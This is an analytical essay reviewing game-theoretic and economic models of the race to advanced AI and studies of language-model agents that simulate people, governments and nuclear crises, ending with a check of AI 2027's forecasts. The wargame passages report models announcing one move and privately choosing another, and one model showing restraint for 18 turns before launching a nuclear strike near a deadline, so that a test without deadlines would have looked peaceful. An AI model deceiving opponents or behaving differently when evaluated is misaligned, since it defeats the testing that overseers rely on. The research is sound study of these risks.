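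A simplified short race shows where a rule would be useful. Suppose an unsafe firm moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and loses everything with probability $r$. Ignore the cost of precautions, and let a prize won at normal speed be worth 1 per unit of time. Two safe firms share the prize and get 0.5 each. Two unsafe firms get about $0.75(1-r)$ each, which is less than 0.5 when $r$ is above one third. An unsafe firm facing a safe one gets $1.5(1-r)$, and the safe one gets nothing.

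A firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe can expect to gain 0.25 from being safe and $1.125(1-r)$ from being unsafe. It will choose to be unsafe unless the risk, $r$, is above about 78 per cent. A safety rule therefore helps the firms when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent. Above that range they are safe without the rule, and below it the rule prevents them from taking a risk that both would expect to gain from.

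The lower limit holds only if the disaster harms no one besides the firms. If a firm's accident also kills bystanders, a gamble that is good for both firms can still be bad for everyone else, so a regulator would have reason to intervene at much smaller risks.

Making the disaster fall on everyone does not make firms more careful, either. Investors normally wait longer when a mistake would cost them more, but in the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) players race however large the catastrophe is. To see why, suppose a rival is about to deploy an AI that has a probability $q$ of causing a catastrophe with cost $D$ to everyone. Going first is worth $W$ if all goes well, and going second is worth $L$. A player compares

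$$(1-q)W - qD \quad \text{with} \quad (1-q)L - qD.$$

The term $qD$ is on both sides, so it doesn't affect the choice. This reasoning holds only if a rival will go ahead regardless with an equally dangerous system. If the rival would also wait, holding back avoids the catastrophe, and the size of the catastrophe affects the choice again.

### RAND's race to AGI

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a RAND model that includes both kinds of rival. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets $A$ and the other gets $B$. If both move at the same pace, each is equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the slower one wins with probability $x$, below one half. If either accelerates, both lose $c$, which represents dangers such as misuse, war or loss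 of control.

Against a rival that has accelerated, a country pays $c$ whatever it does, so it should accelerate too. Against a slow rival, accelerating adds $0.5 - x$ to its chance of winning and pays only if

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c.$$

Suppose $A$ is 100, $B$ is 20 and $x$ is 0.3, so the left side is 16. If the loss from the danger is 10, both countries accelerate whatever each expects the other to do, as in the example of the two loyal advisers. They end up with 50 each instead of 60. If the loss is 20, a country that trusts its rival to stay slow will stay slow too, but if trust fails, both countries racing is also a stable outcome. Economists call this a coordination game. Verification is much more effective in this second case because each country needs only reassurance about its rival, whereas in the first case it must also fear a penalty for accelerating.

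In a second version, the countries keep to one pace over many rounds, and AGI arrives in each round with probability $h$. Until then, each country earns a return on ordinary AI products, $C$ if both are slow and $F$ if it races against a slow rival. Both stay slow if

$$\frac{h}{1-h}\,\big[(0.5-x)(A-B) - c\big] < C - F.$$

With a danger of 10, the bracket is 6. Slow development then has to earn 0.67 more per round than racing if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, and 6 more if the chance is 50 per cent. Slow development is therefore much easier to arrange while both countries think AGI is far away.

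In this model, $h$ is the same whether or not the countries race, so accelerating changes who wins but doesn't bring AGI any closer. The model therefore cannot show how much a slowdown would delay AGI. Abraham and colleagues also give both countries the same beliefs. If one instead put the danger at 20 and the other at 10, the second would accelerate, and the first would then have no reason to stay slow.

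### Which game is it?

Much of the recent argument is about whether the danger or the prize is larger. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the two are linked. A superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, but that is also when its developers would be most likely to lose control of it. Rivals who understood this might attack the project before it finished. On this view, anyone who raises the prize $A$ in RAND's model also has to raise the danger $c$, and the countries are in a coordination game where trust is the main obstacle. But this holds only if $c$ rises enough to offset the larger prize. If $A$ rises from 100 to 1,000 in the example above, the temptation to race rises from 16 to 196, and a danger of 20 is then far too small to deter anyone.

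*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes that racing serves a state's interests, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. RAND's one-round game cannot represent this effect because both sides move at once. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite result in a game between an American and a Chinese player. Cooperation brings them the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

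Researchers can disagree even when their algebra is correct, because they assume different payoffs and nobody can observe the real ones. The models still narrow the dispute, because someone who thinks a race is inevitable needs to explain why leaders will believe the prize is larger than the danger, or why they will never trust each other.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants' choices depended on their opponent's last move, their position in the race and their attitude to risk. Those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, which fits the case in Armstrong's model where weak teams take the largest risks. This also suggests that helping a safe but slow competitor stay in contention could make the race safer. However, participants faced no real catastrophe, so the experiment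 is probably better evidence of how people respond to rivals than of how they respond to fear of a disaster.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, leaves the race aside and considers what a single decision-maker who cared equally about everyone would do. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance of human extinction for each year of use. He made up the 1 per cent to illustrate the method. Everything then depends on how much people value additional consumption compared with staying alive, which he describes with the utility function

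$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $c$ is a person's consumption, and death has a utility of zero. The constant $\bar{u}$ raises the utility of living above zero. Risk aversion, $\gamma$, sets how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as a person gets richer. At $\gamma = 1$, the second term becomes $\ln c$, and utility grows without limit as consumption rises. When $\gamma$ is above 1, utility never exceeds $\bar{u}$, however much the person consumes.

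Judging by what Americans will pay to avoid risks, they value a year of life at about \$250,000, or roughly six times average consumption. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the growth it brings, divided by the yearly risk, exceeds this multiple. At 10 per cent growth and 1 per cent risk, the ratio is 10, which is more than six, so society should start. It should stop once people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption.

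At $\gamma = 1$, that takes 40 years and makes people 55 times richer, with a 33 per cent risk of extinction. At $\gamma = 2$, it takes four and a half years and makes them 57 per cent richer, with a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the ratio is 5, and society should not start at any of these values of $\gamma$.

Rich and poor people may choose differently. At $\gamma = 2$ the multiple is $7c - 1$, where $c$ is a person's consumption relative to the American average. Someone who consumes half the average values a year of life at 2.5 times their own annual spending and would take the gamble with a ratio of 10. Someone who consumes twice the average has a multiple of 13 and would refuse it.

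Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single one at the start. The table gives the largest chance of extinction that society should accept:

| Risk aversion ($\gamma$) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

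The row for $\gamma = 2$ follows from Jones's scale, on which a future without the AI scores 325. A future with 10 per cent growth scores about 342, and even infinite consumption scores only 350, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more money. The tolerable risk is the one at which the gamble's expected score equals 325, so for 10 per cent growth it is $1 - 325/342$, or about 5 per cent.

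Longer lives change the answer because extra years don't lose value in this way, and a person who risks death for a longer life is exchanging years for years. If AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years and the score rises to about 458. When Jones gives the distant future more weight, the tolerable risk falls further for an AI that doesn't extend life, since there is more to lose, but rises above 90 per cent for one that does. Part of that rise comes from counting a larger total population as a benefit. If births stay the same and everyone lives twice as long, twice as many people are alive at any time. Someone who sees no value in a larger population would tolerate less risk.

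Jones names two other omissions. His decision-maker treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, which many people would reject. The decision-maker also cannot delay the AI while researchers make it safer. Allowing delay can reverse the decision. Suppose $\gamma = 2$, growth is 10 per cent, lives are no longer than now, and the AI has a 10 per cent risk today but would have a 2 per cent risk after ten years of safety research. Using it now scores about 308, never using it scores 325, and waiting ten years scores about 331. With longer lives, using it now scores about 412 and waiting scores about 424, so even the prospect of living to 200 does not justify hurrying in this example.

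Jones's cut-offs for tolerable risk are also of limited use to a country in a race, because they apply to someone who can stop everyone from building the AI. If a rival will build it anyway, refusing to build it does not keep the country's own citizens safe.

### What happens to wages

Jones's model gives everyone the same share of the gains, but most people depend on wages. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computers improve, machines can do all the tasks below a rising threshold. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one is of little use without more of the others, much as a restaurant gains little from a second oven if it has only one waiter.

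Automation first makes workers more valuable, because machine work becomes cheap and the tasks only humans can do become the bottleneck. Further automation can then lower wages by leaving more workers than those tasks need. Suppose there are 100 workers, and machines that can do the work of 300. If machines can do 60 per cent of tasks, they supply 5 workers' worth of labour for each percentage point of tasks, while the workers supply only 2.5 for each of the remaining 40. Labour is scarce and wages are high. If machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, there are more than enough workers for the last 10 per cent, and some have to compete with machines. Wages then fall to what a machine would earn for the same work. In this example, labour stops being scarce at 75 per cent automation.

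Building more machines delays that point. With machines that can do the work of 900 people, it comes at 90 per cent. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the result of a race between automation and capital accumulation.

Their four scenarios differ mainly in which tasks are left for humans. In business as usual, there are always harder tasks, machines take over a constant share of those remaining, and wages rise for ever. In the two AGI scenarios, human tasks have a maximum difficulty, which machines reach in 20 years in the baseline version and five in the aggressive one. Output grows up to about ten times as fast as usual in both, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's later overview, emphasises that the collapse begins before machines can do every task. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly takes over many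 office jobs but leaves a long tail of difficult work. Wages fall sharply, then recover once enough capital has built up.

The long-run result thus depends largely on whether human work has a maximum difficulty, which Korinek and Suh settle by assumption. They take the 5 and 20 years from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023. One argument for a maximum is that a brain has finite computing power, so no human task should be infinitely hard. However, people might still insist on human judges and priests, and Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing. Slowing automation could also bring workers large gains, but society would give up a growing share of output.

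Some extensions of the basic model lead to worse outcomes. If production needs minerals or land in fixed supply, growth stalls and wages still collapse. If workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars may earn more and more while most people's work loses its value. The basic model, however, has one representative household that owns all the capital and does all the work. When its wages collapse, its income from machines makes up for the loss, so the model cannot show what happens to families that own no capital.

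### GATE and the twenty-five trillion dollars

Korinek and Suh assume that computing power grows at a fixed rate. *GATE* (2025), an interactive model from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, instead makes it depend on investment. Spending on chips and research increases computing power, which allows AI systems to do more tasks. Output then rises, and part of it pays for more chips. A single planner decides how much to invest, based on the interests of a typical household.

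Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks. The planner in the model would have invested \$25 trillion in AI in 2025, 50 times the size of the \$500 billion Stargate project. The investment is so large because the world pays workers about \$50 trillion a year. If full automation captured all of that, bringing it forward by six months would be worth \$25 trillion.

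One assumption matters more than any other. In GATE, AI can eventually do every task if it has enough computing power, and it needs no robots or other equipment to replace a human. Computing power can grow much faster than the human population, so the supply of workers stops limiting growth. Sceptics expect the tasks that AI can't yet do to hold everything else back. GATE represents this with a number $\rho$, which is further below zero the more tasks depend on one another. Potlogea and Ho use $-0.65$. In a standard formula of this type, unlimited AI work on a share $f$ of tasks, with displaced workers moving to the rest, multiplies the economy's effective labour by at most

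$$\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{(1-\rho)/|\rho|}.$$

This is about 2.5 for $f = 0.3$ and 5.8 for $f = 0.5$. If displaced workers cannot move, the figures are 1.7 and 2.9. Partial automation can therefore support several years of very rapid growth, but the growth ends unless AI keeps taking over new tasks.

To make the model's results less extreme, Potlogea and Ho let AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, made investors uncertain, and stopped displaced workers from changing tasks. Growth was still 12 per cent a year with 40 per cent of tasks automated. In a separate run with only the first two changes, the planner still spent about 15 per cent of world output on AI at the start, down from 24 per cent in the default model. They consider the default model's 23 per cent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI advises against treating the results as precise predictions.

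Potlogea and Ho nonetheless think the results should move people somewhat towards expecting faster growth, and suspect that the world invests too little in AI. That inference is weaker than it looks, because the \$24.5 trillion gap between the planner's investment and one of the largest real projects could mean either that investors are missing an enormous opportunity or that the model omits the things that make them cautious. They admit they can't tell which. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), says the model makes automation too fast by leaving out shortages of training data, and growth too slow by leaving out AI's effect on the rest of science. The model also produces no prices, wages or interest rates, so nobody can check it against what markets expect.

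Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 per cent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). In a growth model from RAND, AI that can replace people completely raises annual growth by an average of 3.8 percentage points compared with AI that only assists them. The median is lower, so a minority of very fast runs raises the average. RAND treats the result as an upper limit because the model assumes that the autonomous AI is safe and aligned.

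### What the equations leave out

GATE makes the same assumption less explicitly. Users can simulate a cap on large training runs, but the model contains no disasters for the cap to prevent, so a safety measure can only appear as lost growth. The race models do include disasters, but they reduce the whole economy to a prize, so they cannot show whether the winner's citizens would share in it.

These models also treat each country as a single decision-maker, with no companies lobbying its ministers and no unemployed voters who might force it to slow down or spend the gains differently. The AI makes no decisions either. A misaligned system appears only as a probability, so it can't deceive anyone or offer one side a deal, as the AI players in the AI Futures exercise could.

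In most of the models, everyone also knows the true risks. Teams know how much danger each shortcut adds, and the decision-maker in Jones's model knows the chance of extinction. Real leaders would have to act on estimates that differ enormously, and a company that wants to continue has an incentive to believe the low ones. Investors in GATE can revise their beliefs as automation proceeds, but only about what AI can do, not about how dangerous it is.

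Finally, disasters in these models come without warning. Armstrong's model has one race and one chance of failure, so no team can see a smaller accident and become more careful. Abraham and colleagues mention that minor accidents could turn the public against AI and slow a country that had accelerated. Adding this to their model could reverse the advice drawn from it, because a reckless country might then be less likely to win than a careful one.

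## Can AI models play the people and governments?

A country in RAND's equations can race or hold back, but it can't bluff, call a summit or change its mind because a minister resigned. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can do all of these if a researcher asks it to play a president. It also costs much less than a room full of officials, and researchers can run the same crisis with it a hundred times. But it's hard to know whether it behaves as a president would.

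### Building a simulated society

The researcher starts with a persona for each agent, a description of who it is. The description can be one line about a nurse in Ohio or many pages about a head of state. On each turn, a program sends the model the persona, the current situation and some record of earlier events, and prompts it for the agent's next action. The record serves as the agent's memory, and the researcher decides what it keeps and what it gradually loses.

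The answers go to a shared environment, which is ordinary software that tracks who owns what, works out the effects of each action and passes the visible results to the other agents. Some designers limit agents to a fixed list of actions, while others let them describe any action in words and use a second model to decide the result. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. The researcher therefore runs the simulation many times and counts how often each outcome occurs.

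An early example, *Generative Agents* (2023), put 25 agents in a small simulated town called Smallville. After two simulated days, the researchers asked every agent whom they knew and whether they had heard about a Valentine's Day party and a mayoral candidate. News had spread, and the share of pairs who knew each other had risen from 16.7% to 74%. Only six of 453 answers about other agents were made up. However, Smallville had no real counterpart to compare these results with.

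### When a programmer writes the rules

In older agent-based models, a simulated AI company might follow a hand-written rule such as "if a rival is ahead, cut safety spending by a tenth". Like the equations in a mathematical model, the rule is easy to inspect but limits what the company can do.

Even very simple agents can be informative. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a few bots that behaved randomly helped groups of people coordinate. In some population models, a small fraction of agents that always cooperate is enough to keep cooperation going. Han and colleagues point out that such models usually treat artificial agents as independent, whereas one company could own thousands of them and give them all the same goal.

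Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, simplifies further. The theory describes a network of individual people and AI systems, but the simulations replace them with four totals, for human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. This means they are not agent-based in the strict sense, although they share the main feature of hand-coded models, which is that the author fixes all the behaviour in advance. The simulations compare three levels of governance:

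| Governance | Coexistence index | AI domination index | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| None | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Excessive | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

Chakraborty then hits each society with a sudden shock to trust, to physical conditions or to governance itself. The moderately governed society recovers in 4.0 to 7.4 units of time. The ungoverned one also seems to recover quickly, but only because it returns to the bad state it was in before. The over-governed society copes well with shocks to trust and physical conditions but needs 85 units to recover from a shock to governance.

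A society that relies heavily on its institutions plausibly suffers most when they fail. But the equations assume that governance calms conflict and restrains AI, and that too much of it holds back useful development. Chakraborty therefore presents the runs as tests of the theory's consistency, not as measurements of any real society. Of 1,225 combinations of starting values, 52.5 per cent led to coexistence and 40.5 per cent to AI domination. These percentages can't be read as probabilities, because nobody knows which starting values resemble the real world.

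When language models play the companies, researchers don't have to write a rule for safety spending, but they also have no written rule to inspect. If a simulated company cuts its safety budget, a researcher can prompt the model for an explanation. That explanation is more text from the same model, though, and may not be the real cause.

### Copies of a thousand Americans

The strongest evidence that agents can resemble real people comes from a study of individuals, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans who roughly matched the country's population. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life and opinions. To create each person's agent, the researchers gave a language model the full interview transcript and told it to imitate that person.

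The people and their agents then answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes. The participants answered them again two weeks later, because people do not always give the same answer twice. The agents matched their person's answers 69 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for random guessing, and the people matched their own earlier answers 81 per cent of the time. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the study's main result of 85 per cent. Agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 71 per cent on this adjusted scale, so the interviews helped considerably.

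Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a policy brief by the same team, still cautions that these systems are not yet reliable. Park and colleagues have since revised the study using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and measured what the agents get wrong. They compared agents given only a person's demographic facts with agents given the person's interview and answers to other survey questions.

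| Measure | People | Agents with demographics | Agents with interviews and surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 1 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

The simulated Americans are too alike and too predictable from their politics. Small differences in spread matter when simulating unrest. Suppose anger about job losses follows a bell curve, and people riot if they are more than two standard deviations angrier than the average real person. About 2.3 per cent of real people would riot. If the simulated people had the same average anger but only 0.87 times the spread, 1.1 per cent of them would riot, and at 0.70 times the spread, 0.2 per cent would. A government that relied on the cruder agents, those with the 0.70 spread, would expect about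 a tenth of the rioters it got.

The last row covers five psychology experiments. The agents were good at ranking the effects from small to large, but they greatly overestimated their size. The number of participants an experiment needs falls with the square of the effect size, so a researcher who planned a study using an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed.

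The agents did worst at economic games, in which people decide whether to share money or trust a partner. On a scale from 0 to 1, their choices differed by 0.27 to 0.29 from those of the people they imitated. This was about as accurate as forecasting that everyone would choose the average, which was off by 0.28. The agents favoured the choices that earned the most money too strongly, and the interviews did not correct this. One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma, the same problem that the two rival states face in an AI race, so the method is weakest at the kind of decision that a simulation of the race most needs to get right.

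AI models may be only slightly better than ordinary statistical models at simulating national opinion. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested a specialised AI system on new questions from families of surveys it had already seen. On average, 4.5 per cent of its simulated respondents would have had to change their answer to match the real survey, compared with 5.1 per cent for a conventional model built on demographics.

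### Models with nuclear weapons

Unlike a survey respondent, a government has to react to others. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), an early study of how agents treat each other, simulated eight imaginary nations. One model played all eight in each simulation, and the models included GPT-4 and Claude 2. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) reports that most of the models in that study escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some started arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear war.

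In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the US and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and that the framing of the scenario strongly affected them. Those models are now several generations old.

Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, six between each pair of models and one between each model and a copy of itself. In each game, the two players led rival nuclear powers, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces. Every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced what it intended to do. It then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to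 all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at once.

The models' memory of older events faded, except for major betrayals, which stayed vivid. Sometimes the software replaced a side's action with a more violent one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated actions that were already extreme. Nuclear threats and strikes made an opponent back down only a quarter of the time. No model used any of the eight available ways to make a concession in about 650 choices.

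GPT-5.2's behaviour varied more from game to game than that of the other models. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack just before time ran out. Luck is unlikely to explain the pattern, because six wins spread at random over the twelve games would all fall in games with deadlines only about 3 per cent of the time. However, Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. An evaluator who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would probably have concluded that it was peaceful.

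The game's design accounts for some of the aggression. Every game ended with a winner, so a side losing on the last turn had little reason to hold back, and nobody had to deal with the aftermath. The human players of Intelligence Rising had much the same incentive. Personas also matter. Payne describes Gemini as a "madman" that cultivated a reputation for unpredictability, but the instructions had told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable, and Gemini made some of its most striking remarks while playing that leader.

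### The same question, five times

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked AI models single questions instead of running games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, then asked eight models each version five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

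In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 was one of the eight models, and it looks much more restrained here than in Payne's study. Part of the gap comes from repetition. A player with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged roughly that length. That is still far below 64 per cent, and the rest of the gap probably comes from having an opponent, a running conflict and a game to win.

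The models were also inconsistent. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. A single run can easily miss such a recommendation. If a model threatens nuclear war one time in five, a researcher has to ask the question 14 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the threat.

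Changing the country the models advised had a larger effect than changing the pressure. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the US. The sentences added to change the pressure changed a model's rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between countries a bias, since real nuclear doctrines differ. They also cite Touchent, who found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. That difference is harder to defend, because the strategic situation is the same in both languages.

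The answer options can also mislead. Two of the models refused to cooperate with arms control about 70 per cent of the time when the only choices were yes and no. In a smaller check of all eight models, the researchers added "None of the above", and the models picked it in 14 of 24 arms control answers. In all 14, the models proposed cooperating on certain conditions, as diplomats usually do. Anyone who simulates an AI treaty with only yes and no as choices will therefore overstate how often governments refuse.

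### AI companies that play themselves

An open-source simulation from May 2026 applies the method to the AI race. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind, and a DeepSeek model plays DeepSeek. In each turn, which represents a year, the companies can message one another, and each takes up to two actions from a list of seven, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or damaging a rival's influence. Panels of three models check that the moves are allowed, score the results and adjust the values of the American and Chinese governments.

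The creators ran the simulation dozens of times, for three simulated years each. When they introduced a breakthrough in alignment research, the companies became more open. When they had governments take partial control of computing power, the companies hoarded resources. Runs in which the companies exchanged messages scored higher on general prosperity. The creators say they need more and longer runs before drawing conclusions.

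The rules make cooperation easier, because companies always tell the truth about their actions. But the list of actions has no safety research and no way to sign an agreement, so the simulation cannot show whether companies would keep one. The scoring matters even more, because companies showed restraint when it gave more weight to the judges' view of their conduct and rushed to get chips when it gave more weight to resources. Claude improved most from its starting position, but the judges are themselves Claude, GPT and Gemini models, with none from DeepSeek.

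The creators cite an experiment by Madmoun and Lahlou in which a simple communication channel raised cooperation among AI agents from 0 to 96.7 per cent. But messages may help much less where each side gains by cheating, as in the example of the two loyal advisers. Developers also train models to be helpful and honest, so agents may keep promises that a company under pressure from its investors would break.

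### Too alike and too well read

One reader of the May 2026 simulation asked whether there was evidence that the agents behaved reasonably, and the creators had no outside data to offer. In answer to another question, they pointed to similarities with Intelligence Rising, such as blocs that follow national borders and unequal power among developers. But they had partly built in those similarities by setting each company's starting resources and placing it under the American or Chinese government.

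Similarities between simulations are weak evidence if the agents were trained on accounts of the earlier ones. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns that agents may replay real events from their training data instead of working out what to do. In Payne's games, the models discussed escalation ladders and the line between conventional and nuclear war much as Herman Kahn did in the 1960s. Payne thinks they drew this logic from the situation, because the instructions did not explain Kahn's theory. But the instructions used terms such as "escalation control", and the models' training data almost certainly included a great deal about Kahn.

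The same problem affects simulations of the AI race. A model that plays an AI company has probably seen *AI 2027* and many arguments about it, so it may race because the companies in that story do. Jensen and colleagues reduced the risk by rewriting their scenarios until they no longer described a particular historical case. The models still drew on information about real countries. In one sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. That information is useful for playing China, but it is hard to tell whether a model is using it or reciting it.

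Large numbers of agents do not solve these problems. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* also reports that agents may grow more alike during long simulations. If 1,000 agents run on one model, they are likely to share some of its mistakes. When the errors of any two agents have a correlation of $r$, the average of $n$ agents is only as reliable as that of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent ones. With 1,000 agents and a correlation of just 0.05, that is about 20.

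People who build these agents can reply that the errors are measurable and shrinking. Park and colleagues removed about half of the typical distortion by using interviews and surveys, and 69 per cent by further training a smaller model on the same material. Builders can also say that critics hold language models to a higher standard than hand-coded agents, whose rules are often guesses, or human players, who may be students playing presidents.

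The first reply is convincing for surveys but less so for crises. Park and colleagues could check each agent against the person it imitated, but researchers cannot repeat an emergency to check an agent against a president. Neither improvement fixed the agents' behaviour in the economic games. The second reply is fair, but it only shows that the older methods are weak too.

### Where the agents are still useful

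Language-model agents are useful when a wrong answer does little harm or is easy to spot. Before RAND invites a dozen officials to an exercise, for example, it could run the scenario a hundred times with agents to find unclear instructions or a move that always wins. If the agents behave oddly, the organisers lose an afternoon. Letting models fill roles in the AI Futures Project's online game also seems reasonable, because players who are there to learn need a challenging opponent more than an accurate one.

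Agents can also look for the kind of loopholes that worry Paz. A regulator could tell a hundred agents to find ways around a draft rule, then give the results to a lawyer. The lawyer can check whether a loophole is real without knowing whether the agent that found it resembles a company director. If the agents found no loopholes, that would be only weak evidence that the rule has none.

It would be a mistake to use the agents to estimate how likely a war is, how many people would protest or whether China would keep a treaty. The answers depend on how real people behave under pressure, and no one has shown that the agents reproduce that behavior accurately.

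If a defence ministry plans to use a model as an adviser, the model's behaviour in a simulated crisis is direct evidence about that adviser, whether or not a human adviser would behave the same way. The ministry would have to test the exact system it meant to use, because different instructions, documents or tools could change the answers, as Jensen and colleagues warn. The test should also include a deadline.

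## How reliable are the results?

Nobody can run the transition to advanced AI beforehand, so there are only partial tests of whether a simulation of it is reliable. By contrast, a defence ministry can test an AI adviser by running the exact system it means to use.

The most obvious test of a simulation's reliability is whether the events in it later happen. Researchers can also ask whether the players behave like the real actors, or whether the simulation gets causes right, such as whether inspections make treaties last longer. An official may care only whether taking part leads to better decisions.

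A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. A fire drill teaches office workers where the exits are, even though it doesn't predict when the building will burn and the workers don't behave like frightened people. A poll can predict an election without explaining why people voted as they did.

For most AI exercises, the evidence on the last three tests is thin. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that their players, mostly Americans and Europeans, were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, but doubted that this confidence made their portrayals accurate. Even Americans struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one. The facilitators believe the game changed many players' minds about how much AI could transform society, but they formed that impression during the sessions and just afterwards, and changing people's minds doesn't guarantee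 that they will make better decisions. There is more evidence about prediction, because some forecasters have written down numbers that others can check.

### AI 2027 against events

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) state that their goal in *AI 2027* is predictive accuracy, so it is fair to judge their forecasts by that standard. The title is easy to misread because 2027 was the single year in which they thought AGI was most likely to arrive when they published it, but their median dates were later. If an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and less in each later year, 2027 is the most likely year, but the event will probably happen after 2027.

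Readers took the scenario seriously partly because Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier AI forecasts had been good. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises a 2021 post in which he described the next five years of AI. It also lists some misses. He expected the US to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he expected did not appear. His record is impressive, but many people make forecasts and the lucky ones become famous. If 200 people each had a 1 per cent chance of doing that well by luck, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one of them did.

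The new scenario's creators were the first to grade it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the quantities they had predicted moved at about 65 per cent of the expected pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
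| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | \$18 billion | About \$20 billion |
| Leading company worth \$500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The best SWE-bench score was 72 per cent when *AI 2027* made its prediction, so AI models made only about a fifth of the expected gain. Forecasters in a separate survey also overestimated the models, predicting a score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 81. But they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half, whereas *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast was close.

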